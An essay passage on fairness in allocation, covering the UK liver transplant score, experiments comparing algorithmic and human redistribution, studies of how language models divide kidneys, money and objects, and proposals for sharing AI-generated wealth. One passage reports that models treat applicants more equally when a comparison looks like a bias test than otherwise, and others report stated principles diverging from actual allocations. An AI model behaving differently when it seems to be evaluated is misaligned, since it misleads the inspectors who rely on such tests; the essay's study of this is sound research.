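A second error was harder to defend, because the model predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. That lowered the predicted benefit of a transplant for patients with cancer, and they rarely received livers through the score during the scheme's first three years. The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer from different data, which probably explains the mistake and why nobody noticed it sooner. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), a letter in The Lancet, argued that patients and doctors need to be able to understand how such a system reaches its decisions. The authority had updated the model in October 2022, and in May 2023 it removed the effect of another factor, whether the patient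 was in hospital.

Better data could correct both errors, but some objections were to the principle. Doctors told the BBC and the Financial Times that young patients had often been born with liver disease or developed it as children, while older patients' disease was more often linked to drinking or other habits. How much control people had over their situation also affects views on welfare. A score based on predicted survival takes no account of such control, and Narayanan and colleagues doubt that any committee would want to decide how large a penalty drinkers should get. They accept that a health service may choose to maximise years of life, but only after a democratic decision, and not because years are easier to count than other things people care about.

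Patients also wanted the score to include quality of life. One patient in the charities' response had an itch so severe that she could hardly sleep or work. If such a patient would survive the next five years with or without a transplant, her score is zero. If the health service valued a year with the itch at 0.4 of a healthy year and a year after the transplant at 0.9, she would gain 5 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 2.5 healthy years. The scheme instead sets aside about 10% of the livers offered to non-urgent adults, chosen at random, for patients like her.

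These weights can also do harm. If a patient has a lifelong disability that a new liver won't change, and officials value each year of that patient's life at 0.7, saving the patient counts for less than saving somebody without the disability. The health service could avoid this by counting only the suffering that a transplant would relieve, but it would still need a reliable way to measure that suffering. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement by a charity for people with a bile duct disease, accepts that no well-tested tools for this exist yet.

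### Who could question the score

The Financial Times investigated the scheme in November 2023 through the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. Narayanan and colleagues recount that she found out about the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web calculator, built by a surgeon who had studied the score, and saw how much her age mattered.

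Her complaint was partly about having no say, and a more accurate formula would not have answered it. Patients had taken part in a consultation, as the 2015 warning shows, but the authority kept the five-year limit when it launched the scheme and again in its 2022 revision. Patients had no power to correct the rule, much as the Indonesian villagers could not stop a formula from overruling their rankings.

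The authority's main defence was that the scheme saved lives. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years, and survival after transplants did not get worse. The longer record is less clear. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Under the scheme, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. The pandemic disrupted transplants, and the switch from regional to national sharing happened at the same time as the new score, so these figures don't show the effect of the score alone.

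### The scheme in 2026

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. Seven patient organisations asked it to publish and explain the calculation, reconsider the weight given to age and take account of quality of life. The draft recommendations largely met these demands. PSC Support reports that they included a simpler score based on need, an end to using age as an unadjusted factor, a calculator for working out a patient's priority, and an appeals process. The charity wanted appeals to start immediately, and it wanted transplant centres to keep choosing who gets livers that fall outside the scheme until the new system had proved fair, because doctors had used those livers to help patients whom the score disadvantaged.

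If older patients do die sooner than younger ones with similar test results, a score that ignores age will underestimate their risk of dying, and more of them may die waiting. Narayanan and colleagues would prefer better data, or a rule that keeps the ages of recipients within limits that society has agreed on. They concede, though, that ignoring age may be easier to defend to the public.

The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written some of the research that criticised the score. The change will take time, since the charity complained that some adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026) still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

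NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians told its liver advisers in late 2025 that they would help to make any changes so "that no patients are disadvantaged" (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025). If that means nobody will wait longer than before, it is impossible with a fixed number of livers. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, had told the BBC that "any adjustment to favour one particular group will inevitably disadvantage another group". More livers would ease the conflict. In July 2026, the British Liver Trust welcomed the approval of a procedure that supplies a donor's liver with oxygenated blood before surgeons remove it. The procedure could make hundreds more transplants possible.

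## Whether people accept a division made by a machine

The British liver patients objected to a formula because of its five-year limit and their lack of influence. A committee of doctors could have given them the same grounds for complaint. To find out whether it matters that a machine decides, researchers have to keep the division the same and change who makes it. In the closest test so far, most people chose an algorithm over a human stranger to divide their earnings, but then rated human decisions slightly higher. They cared much more about whether a decision followed a recognisable principle than about who made it. Language models often do badly at this because the rule they follow can change with the wording of the question.

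### An algorithm or a stranger

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) ran an online experiment with 212 people, nearly all students, from the University of Hamburg's pool of volunteers. Most were players, who could first earn 100 tokens by tossing a coin, up to 200 by counting zeros in grids of digits, and 100 by solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. These tasks represented luck, effort and talent, so a decider could divide the tokens fairly in several ways, for example by equalising all of them or only those from the coin toss.

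Each player then had six partners in turn, saw how many tokens each of them had, and chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens. The human was a stranger who received a flat fee and was told to "make a fair decision". The algorithm imitated 506 people in Britain and Germany who had answered a survey about the same tasks. For instance, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76% of these people left the tokens as they were and 22% split them equally, so the algorithm made each choice with the matching probability.

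Players chose the algorithm over a human 63% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to want it mainly as protection against bias, so in some sessions they showed everyone, including the human decider, which of two paintings each person preferred. Sharing even a trivial preference like this can make people favour their own group. In these sessions, players chose the algorithm 64% of the time, and the figure was about the same whether they could expect to gain or lose from favouritism. Players who had earned more than their partner by effort or talent were somewhat more likely to choose the human.

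This result was a surprise because earlier research had found people reluctant to let machines make moral decisions. But the machine applied the combined judgement of 506 people, and players may have preferred that to the judgement of one stranger. Chugunova and Luhan doubt that fear of an eccentric decider explains the choice, because the choice had no link to players' attitudes to risk. Even so, a player who is comfortable with risk could think that 506 people judge fairness better than one. An experiment could separate a preference for the machine from a preference for the group's judgement by having a human clerk apply the survey answers.

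### Gains, losses and muddled principles

After the last round, players saw every decision and rated how satisfied they were with it and how fair it was, both on seven-point scales. The estimates below compare each player's ratings of different decisions and adjust for the number of tokens transferred.

| Feature of the decision | Effect on satisfaction | Effect on fairness rating |
|---|---|---|
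| A human made it | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| It followed no single principle | −0.78 | −1.38 |
| The player lost tokens overall | −0.52 | −0.90 |
| The player got the type of decider they had chosen | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |

The algorithm drew its decision about each task separately, so its decisions could form a combination that fits no common idea of fairness. This happened in 13% of its decisions and 3% of the human ones. Multiplying that ten-point difference by 1.38 gives a disadvantage of about 0.14 points in fairness, on top of the 0.24 in the table. A better program would avoid the 0.14-point disadvantage.

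The remaining preference for human decisions is also uncertain. Human deciders equalised more often than the algorithm did, and statistical adjustments may not fully remove the effect of this difference. Chugunova and Luhan also ran sessions in which players could not choose the decider. When an analysis included these sessions and compared different players, the human advantage shrank to 0.17 points for satisfaction and 0.12 for fairness, and the fairness gap was no longer statistically significant.

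Players' own gains affected their satisfaction more than their view of fairness. If the player's lead over the partner stayed the same, an extra 100 tokens raised satisfaction by 0.8 to 1.4 points, depending on the task, but had no significant effect on the fairness rating. An overall loss lowered both ratings, so players did not entirely separate fairness from self-interest.

The players' own fairness principles mattered less. In every round, players had also stated which division they would consider fair, and the difference between that division and the actual one had no significant effect on their fairness ratings. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022), where Chugunova works, concludes that people regard any division that follows a fairness principle as fair, even if the principle isn't theirs.

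If that held generally, an AI would need only a rule that people recognise as a principle, even if not everyone shares it. But players earned less than €9 on average, and it is easier to tolerate someone else's principle when so little money is at stake. The larger analysis also found limits to this tolerance. When the actual division differed from a player's ideal by 100 talent tokens, satisfaction fell by about 0.6 points and the fairness rating by about 0.4, though the second effect passed only a lenient statistical test.

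### Public decisions

People may feel differently about a machine that governs them. In an experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, 572 people each judged one of three arrangements for EU decisions: politicians alone, an AI system alone, or both together. They rated how much influence citizens had, how good the process was and how good the results were. They thought politicians alone gave citizens the most influence. They saw no difference in process or results between politicians alone and politicians working with AI, but they tended to consider AI alone illegitimate.

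The Hamburg players preferred an algorithm and the people in the EU study did not, but the human alternatives were very different. The Hamburg players were comparing the algorithm with an anonymous stranger who answered to nobody, while the people in the EU study were comparing it with politicians, whom voters can remove. The EU study also asked about the right to decide, and someone can be happy for an algorithm to divide a few euros without thinking it should have political power.

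Surveys about trust in AI are a poor substitute for either experiment. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, asked 2,100 people in Hungary about automated decisions in medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and investment. People can usually find out later whether a diagnosis or an investment was right, so they can base their trust on a machine's record. They can't check a division of money this way when they disagree about what is fair.

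### A say, consistency, explanation and appeal

Research on procedural justice examines why people accept decisions that go against them. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologists John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found that people in a dispute thought a procedure fairer if they could present their own case. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal later proposed rules for a fair procedure, including consistency, freedom from bias, accurate information and a way to correct mistakes. Later research added the need to explain decisions. Experiments have tested only some of these features with machines.

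Consistency has the clearest support. In the Hamburg experiment, unprincipled decisions had the largest effect of any feature in the table, and players did not penalise the algorithm for them significantly more or less than they penalised human deciders. Freedom from bias also mattered. Satisfaction and fairness ratings were both about a third of a point lower when everyone could see the painting choices. The human deciders showed no sign of favouring their own group, so the possibility of favouritism was enough to lower the ratings.

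In Hamburg, players who could choose the decider were 0.04 points more satisfied than those who could not and rated fairness 0.02 points lower, and either gap could easily be chance. But these players had no influence on the rule, and if their partner disagreed about the decider, the partner's choice had an even chance of being used. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students chose the rule itself, and those who received transfers then worked harder than those who had a rule imposed on them. Choosing the rule may therefore matter more to people than choosing who applies it.

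The evidence doesn't separate the effect of explanation from other factors. In the flower-sharing game, players preferred a simple rule to a trained AI, but the rule had also been explained to them more fully, which may be why they preferred it. None of these experiments let people appeal, although liver patients asked to be able to. A trial could give half the participants the right to have a person review the machine's decision. The most useful ratings would come from those who appealed and lost, because they would show whether people value the right to appeal even when it doesn't change the result.

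### How language models divide objects and money

The algorithm in Hamburg had known probabilities for every case, but researchers have to infer a language model's rule from its answers. Hosseini and Khanna gave four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) ten problems that economists had earlier given to people. The task in each was to find the fairest way to divide three to six objects, sometimes with money as well, among a few people who valued them differently. Every model answered each problem 100 times.

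The researchers use a smaller example to show how standards of fairness can conflict. Suppose Mia values three objects at 45, 20 and 35, and Leo values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Mia gets | Leo gets | Value to Mia | Value to Leo | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third object | First | 35 | 35 | Equal value |
| First | Second | 45 | 40 | Envy-free |
| First | Second and third | 45 | 65 | Maximin |
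| First and third | Second | 80 | 40 | Largest total |

A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share. The first two divisions leave one object unused, and the equal one is worse for both people than the envy-free one. Choosing the equal division therefore shows a strong commitment to equality.

People were often committed to equal division, but the models rarely were. In one problem, where the perfectly equal division met no other standard, 33% of people proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. Across all the problems, 51% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were envy-free, compared with 44% of people's. Llama 3's most common type of answer, at 31%, produced the largest total but was not equal, envy-free or maximin, and it was not among people's five most common types.

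The models also rarely used money to even things out. In another problem, three people could each get an object, worth 45, 40 and 45 to them, and there were 5 units of money to hand out. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45, and 55% of people found it. GPT-4o gave this solution in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while the other two models never did.

Two of the models chose very differently when given a list of options. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 still almost never picked it. The models' explanations show that they tended to hand out objects one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely leads to an equal division and may explain the change. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have favoured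 equality all along but been unable to find an equal division without the list. If so, their free answers reflected the limits of their calculation as much as any idea of fairness.

Assigning a model a role had less predictable effects. Even when the instructions told the models that they cared about minimising inequality, GPT-4o minimised it in about 17% of its answers, and the other models hardly ever did. When a model had to play one of the recipients, its answers changed, sometimes in its own favour and sometimes against it. People's answers did not change significantly when they were among the recipients.

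### Newer models and stricter standards

Later models are better at calculation, but their answers are not reliably closer to people's. Han and colleagues' study of pirate treasure compared people's judgements with those of models including Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and GPT-5.6-Terra (2026). GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time, while Phi-4, a much smaller and older model, did so 67% of the time.

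Most models were stricter than people. Asked whether their share was acceptable, people said yes 73% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 30%. Asked whether to keep the share or swap it, people kept it 31% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 26%, so the wording of the question affected people's answers much more than the model's. If GPT-5.6-Terra negotiated for somebody, it might reject a settlement that its client would have accepted. Many people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left them worse off, which most of the models never did.

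Shi and colleagues had 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 assign work, and found that limiting the length of their answers made the distribution more unequal, while threats and temptations in the instructions made it more equal. They also tested a simple rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest, with ties going to the most productive. On their combined score for output and equality, this rule beat all 20 language models, and assigning tasks at random beat 15 of them. Because the score includes equality, somebody who cared only about output would rank these methods differently. But an organisation that wants this balance could do better with the one-sentence rule, which anyone can check.

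### Stated principles and actual allocations

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. The distinction matters for acceptance because a developer might publish a model's stated principles and ask the public to approve them. If the model then divides resources differently, people will have approved a rule it doesn't follow.

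An experiment on kidney allocation shows how easily such an account can mislead. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models read about two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had a harmful habit such as smoking or heavy drinking. Models and people gave almost the same average rating of that patient's responsibility for the habit, 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5.

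People and the models disagreed about who should get the kidney. Given a choice between either patient and a random draw, 68% of people chose the patient without the habit. Models did so in 9% of answers with extended reasoning and 25% without it, and most of their other answers chose the random draw. A clinician who had seen only the models' views on responsibility, and not their answers about the allocation itself, would have predicted the wrong allocations. But the models also rated it more unfair to decide by behaviour than people did (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9), so their choices matched one of their stated views.

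Even then, the answer may not carry over to another resource. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, divide $10,000 among people asking for help with medical bills, rent or education. Here the cause of the hardship mattered a great deal. On average, people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more than people who had made a choice that turned out badly, who in turn got $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. A mention of recovery added another $795.

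The two studies used different models and different wording, so they don't prove that any one model contradicts itself. Money, unlike a kidney, can also be divided, and a model could give a drinker less because the money might not solve the problem. The kidney scenarios ruled out that reason by making the patients' medical prospects equal. Still, the way the models shared out the aid would surprise people who knew only that models don't penalize bad habits in medicine.

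Lukk also found that models behave differently when a comparison looks like a test for bias. When requests differed only in names that suggested race or gender, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, the average gap between white and other applicants rose from $36 to $121. Part of that rise may be chance, because the measure ignores the direction of each gap and so counts random variation as a difference. Even so, an inspector who used only requests that differed by name would judge the models too favourably.

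Models can also fail to carry out a principle they appear to be following. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model OSS-120B to match people with houses or partners according to ranked preferences. The outcomes often failed the standard that the model seemed to be applying, even when it only had to pick a correct answer from a list. The models also seldom identified cases in which no outcome could meet the standard.

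Han and colleagues recommend that a model report which criterion it applied along with each decision. That would help people object, but the report could be wrong for the reasons above. Someone would have to check it against the actual division, which is easy for an equal split and much harder for a matching of hundreds of people.

### One rule for everyone

A single model can also replace many different judgements with one. Suppose a hundred hospitals each ask a local doctor to decide the kidney case, and the doctors' views match those of the people in the study. About 68 would choose the patient without the habit, 29 would draw at random and three would choose the other patient, so the patient without the habit would have about an 82% chance of getting the kidney. If all the hospitals used reasoning models instead, and every answer that didn't favour that patient was a random draw, the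 chance would be about 55%. Neither number is obviously right, but switching to the models would change the odds at every hospital at once, without anyone having voted for it.

If the same rule were used everywhere, similar patients would have the advantage of similar chances wherever they lived. But this also removes a safeguard. People can sometimes try another official after one turns them down, but if the decision comes from a widely used model, they may get the same answer wherever they apply. Using a different company's model may not provide a second opinion either, since the 11 models that Zhao and colleagues tested came from several companies and all chose justice over the other medical values on offer.

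Human populations disagree with one another more than the models do. Judging by the sixty-country bonus experiment, any single rule for dividing lottery winnings would go against the views of most people in China or most people in Canada. The human answers in the kidney and treasure studies came mostly from Western participants, so a model that matched them perfectly could still match people elsewhere poorly.

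Training a model on people's answers does not necessarily preserve their disagreements. When Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 and Gemma 3 this way, any gains came mostly from copying the most common answer. The usual measure of success favors such copying. If 60% of people accept a share and 40% reject it, a model that always accepts will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while one that accepts 60% of the time, as the population does, will agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A developer who chose the higher-scoring model would therefore get one that never gives the answer held by 40% of people.

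## Dividing wealth made by AI among people who disagree

When the language models divided kidneys and aid, somebody else had supplied the resource. An advanced AI could one day produce much of the wealth it hands out, and people would then disagree about who has a claim to that wealth as well as how to share it. Spectators in the merit version of the bonus experiment knew which worker had produced more. But if an AI produces most of the wealth, its owners, its engineers, the people whose writing trained it, and the public whose laws and power grids it depends on can all say that the wealth wouldn't exist without them.

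### Dividends, funds, pledges and floors

Companies, politicians and researchers have discussed five main options: equal dividends, a public wealth fund, a pledge by firms to give away extreme profits, a guaranteed minimum, and leaving the gains with the owners. Some of these can be combined. For example, a public wealth fund can pay out its returns as equal dividends.

US Senator Bernie Sanders combined the two in a bill he introduced on 18 June 2026. AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would have to give half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, according to Fortune (2026). *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current prices and proposes paying out 5% of it a year. The annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million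 Americans. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and they would use the fund's shareholder votes to block company decisions that hurt the public.

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*). Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that OpenAI didn't specify in the proposal where the money would come from. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, has elsewhere suggested that large companies pay a yearly levy, in shares, worth 2.5% of their market value. If they issued new shares for this and the fund never sold any, it would own half of each company after about 28 years, so the levy could eventually lead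 to as large a public stake as Sanders' tax. In the shorter term, OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

Firms could also commit to sharing future profits from AI while they still have little to give. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a legal pledge to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The amount would depend on the size of a firm's profits relative to world economic output.

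| Profits as a share of world output | Part of the profits in this bracket that the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a firm makes $5 trillion in profit in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of its profits between $0.268 trillion and $2.68 trillion, which is $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. In total it owes $488 billion, about a tenth of its profits. Divided equally among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each.

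A firm might sign because it would probably never have to pay, which keeps the expected cost low. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxes might be better overall. But a pledge requires persuading only individual firms, not a political majority, and it can pay people in countries that have no AI companies to tax. They also want the money to be distributed legitimately, "so that people feel the money is being spent fairly". This describes perceived legitimacy, which a fund could achieve through good publicity without having any right to decide how the money is distributed.

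Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) is the most detailed company proposal for a guaranteed minimum, and it ties its measures to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would give more people investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to people who had used up their benefits. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks and people stayed out of work for years, benefits would stop following past wages and move towards a common floor, partly because wage-based benefits would be harder to defend as fair. The framework therefore starts with benefits that resemble a reward for past work and moves towards equal benefits as jobs disappear.

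Anthropic lists universal basic income, a regular payment of the same amount to everyone, as a possible measure for that last stage but does not endorse it yet. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a large basic income would probably be only a small part of a solution. A basic income gives everyone an equal share and puts a floor under incomes, but it doesn't make total incomes equal, because people keep whatever else they have.

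The remaining option is to leave the gains with the owners. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model what would happen. Everyone has one brain, so the ability to work is spread fairly evenly, but ownership is not. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In their model, once AI can do every essential task, computers and robots become the scarce resource that limits growth, and their owners receive a rising share of all income.

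Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies that share out capital or its returns would reduce inequality for long. A basic income fixed in dollars would fall behind as average incomes grew. If they doubled every ten years, the payment would be half as large a share of average income after a decade. The economists take no position on how much inequality is too much, so someone who thinks owners of capital deserve their gains could accept the whole model and still oppose redistribution.

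Opponents of public ownership also have practical arguments. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists property rights, the risk of discouraging investment, and doubts about forecasts of job losses. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge Sanders' bill as unconstitutional. It also reports that large US technology firms spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Investors who expected to lose half of what they built might build less, leaving less to share.

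Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that public ownership ties the public interest to company profits. A government that depended on dividends from AI companies might hesitate to regulate them. Sanders relies on the commissioners to prevent this, but they would also manage a fund whose payments shrink when the companies earn less.

The sums may also be too small for the largest problem they are meant to solve. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the magazine Prospect. Sanders' $350 billion would replace about 3% of that. The fund would grow if AI did, but for now $1,000 a year could only supplement wages.

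### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans support sharing AI wealth when pollsters ask about it directly. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) surveyed 1,690 US adults in June and found that 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support was 82% among Democrats, 77% among independents and 59% among Republicans. Other respondents, chosen at random, saw a version that named Sanders. Overall support in that group was 64%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but Republican support was only 48%.

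Support for sharing looks weaker when people choose from a list of policies. In a separate June survey of 1,000 people, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), respondents could tick any of seven policies. The most popular, at only 39.9%, was taxing AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend, just ahead of free retraining at 37.3%. Only 8.7% wanted the government to do nothing. The results don't contradict each other, because the two surveys described different policies and people often leave boxes unticked for ideas they would support if asked directly. The second survey is a better guide to what people would ask for without prompting.

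A much larger survey suggests that people prefer help with work. CSAIP, a US group that promotes policies for spreading AI's gains, describes the survey in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). Respondents read short arguments for and against each of 79 policies before answering, and supporters outnumbered opponents for 61 of them. But training and other labour market policies had significantly more support than taxes, income support or public ownership.

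People also disagree about the form a payment should take. According to Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, most groups' first choice was cash from a tax on AI profits, but the youngest adults leaned towards ownership stakes, public funds and retraining.

"Everyone should benefit" could mean $10 a year or an equal share of everything, so the 65% in the Just Capital survey may agree on very little. The pollsters asked about policies but didn't ask whether the owners had earned their wealth or whether an AI should divide it. All these respondents were also American, and attitudes to lucky winners varied widely between countries in the bonus experiment.

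### A hundred voters who disagree about who earned it

The fairness types from that experiment suggest that the division people would accept could depend a lot on where they believe the wealth came from. The next example is inferred from those types and is not a finding about how anyone would vote.

How people want to divide AI wealth can depend on how they think it was made, even if their principles stay the same. Suppose a community of 100 people has 50 meritocrats, 30 egalitarians and 20 libertarians. If they think the owners got rich by luck, by happening to buy the right shares at the right time, the 80 meritocrats and egalitarians have reason to favour equal shares. If they think the owners and builders earned the wealth through skill and risk, the meritocrats have reason to side with the libertarians, and those 70 people would leave the money where it is.

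In a vote between equal shares and leaving the money with the owners, equal shares would win if more than 20 of the 50 meritocrats attributed the wealth to luck. Someone could therefore influence the vote without debating justice, by telling meritocrats a convincing story about how the owners got rich.

Sanders instead says that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". *Democratising AI* (2023) similarly describes shared profits as recognition of the labour and creativity in the training data. This argument is about contribution, so it might persuade meritocrats who would reject an appeal to luck. But it doesn't directly justify equal dividends for Americans. A prolific writer contributed more than someone who published nothing, many contributors are dead, and most of humanity lives outside the United States. If Sanders' fund divided its $350 billion equally among everyone in the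 world, each person would get about $43 a year.

*Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (Westerstrand, 2024) points out that Nozick's theory of entitlement also covers the rectification of past injustice. A follower of Nozick could therefore conclude that a company that trained its AI on books it had no right to use might owe compensation to their authors, but nothing to the rest of the public. The bonus experiment would not have distinguished this person from a libertarian who accepts any outcome, because neither worker had taken anything from anyone.

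Now suppose that ten of the 100 people own an AI that earns $10 million a year, and that everyone votes on principle, not for personal gain. The community considers leaving the money with the owners, sharing half of it equally, or sharing all of it equally. It then adds a fourth option, a floor of $30,000.

| Option | Each of the 10 owners gets | Each of the other 90 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it | $1,000,000 | $0 |
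| Floor of $30,000 | $730,000 | $30,000 |
| Share half | $550,000 | $50,000 |
| Share all | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Suppose also that 15 of the meritocrats think the wealth came from luck, 20 think the owners earned all of it, and 15 think the owners earned half of it. If people prefer options where the amount taken from the owners is closer to what they think is right, they rank the four options like this.

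| Voters | Number | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarians, and meritocrats who see luck | 45 | Share all | Share half | Floor | Leave it |
| Meritocrats who think half was earned | 15 | Share half | Floor | The other two tie | |
| Libertarians, and meritocrats who think all was earned | 40 | Leave it | Floor | Share half | Share all |

No one ranks the floor first or last. It is the second choice of 55 people, and the other 45 prefer it to leaving everything with the owners. In votes between two options, it beats sharing everything by 55 to 45 and leaving everything with the owners by 60 to 40. But it loses to sharing half by 60 to 40, so it is not the most popular compromise, even though it is widely tolerable.

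The floor's advantage over sharing half is that people don't have to agree on how much the owners earned, only on what a person needs for a decent life. This works only if they base the floor on need. A floor of $50,000 would produce the same incomes as sharing half, and one of $100,000 the same as sharing everything, so people who disagree about who earned the money could easily disagree about the height of the floor for the same reason. The student groups who chose floors behind a veil of ignorance also disagreed widely about how high to set them.

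Growth would make a fixed floor easier for the owners to accept. If the AI's earnings doubled, a floor of $30,000 would take 13.5% of them instead of 27%. But egalitarians would like it less each year, because the owners' incomes would rise while the floor stayed the same. A strict libertarian would reject even a tiny compulsory payment, though not a voluntary commitment to pay, such as the Windfall Clause.

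### The same rule for different reasons

A second choice that everyone can tolerate may be only a truce, which a side has no reason to keep once it is strong enough to suppress the others. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls hoped for something more stable, an overlapping consensus in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. For example, a Catholic and an atheist who both believe in religious freedom will go on defending it even if their own side gains the power to suppress the other.

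In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel applied this idea to AI. He argued that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse as fair, rather than try to discover the one true moral theory and build it into their systems. He suggested that such agreement might already exist on human rights.

A floor, meaning a guaranteed minimum for everyone, looks like a good candidate for a rule that people with different views of fairness could accept. Egalitarians can support it because it narrows the gap between rich and poor, utilitarians because money does more good for poor people than for rich ones, and people who care about need because it pays for essentials. Even Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman, two of the best-known defenders of free markets, supported some form of guaranteed minimum. John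 Rawls thought that a minimum covering basic needs belonged among a society's constitutional essentials. He left out his difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, because he thought reasonable people would go on disagreeing about it.

This agreement covers only part of the money. In the example, the floor costs $2.7 million, and egalitarians and libertarians would still disagree about how to divide the other $7.3 million.

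The 40 voters who want to leave the money alone might also accept the floor only because they would lose a vote. The agreement would then be a truce, which depends on a balance of power that AI could upset. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that people in developed economies would lose the leverage they had when their work was essential to producing wealth. Workers who could no longer strike would have little to threaten the owners with if the owners stopped paying. The richer player in the investment game was protected because the others needed that player's coins, but here the majority would have nothing anyone needed.

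Agreement across borders is even harder. Westerstrand repeats Sen's objection that Rawls's theory fits the global context poorly, and adds that most AI systems are controlled by companies that operate under many governments, some of them undemocratic. Gabriel's appeal to human rights partly answers this, since most governments have at least signed up to them. But declarations of rights cover what everyone should have in much more detail than which country's companies should pay for it.

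### Different rules for different goods

Perhaps people disagree because they are looking for a single rule. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that each kind of good should be shared out by its own principle, which depends on what the good means to the people who share it. Medical care should go to the sick, for example, and prizes to the best competitors. For Walzer, injustice arises mainly when people can use one kind of good to get another that should be shared out by a different principle, as when rich people can buy court verdicts or political office.

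David Miller argues instead that the right principle depends on the relationship between people. In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), he favours need within close communities such as families, desert among people who work together for a common purpose, and equality among fellow citizens. Either theory could help explain why so many Europeans support both need and desert.

AI wealth is a hard case for Walzer because it arrives as money, which people can turn into almost anything else. A government could divide it by purpose, paying for medical care according to need and giving the rest out equally. Sanders' plan moves in this direction, since he hopes the fund will eventually guarantee health care, education and housing as well as cash. But somebody still has to decide how much goes to each purpose. If one American in a hundred needed a treatment costing $50,000, paying for it would take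 about $170 billion, nearly half of the fund's yearly payout. Officials could use Walzer's principle to decide which patients should get the treatment, but not whether to nearly halve everyone else's dividend to pay for it.

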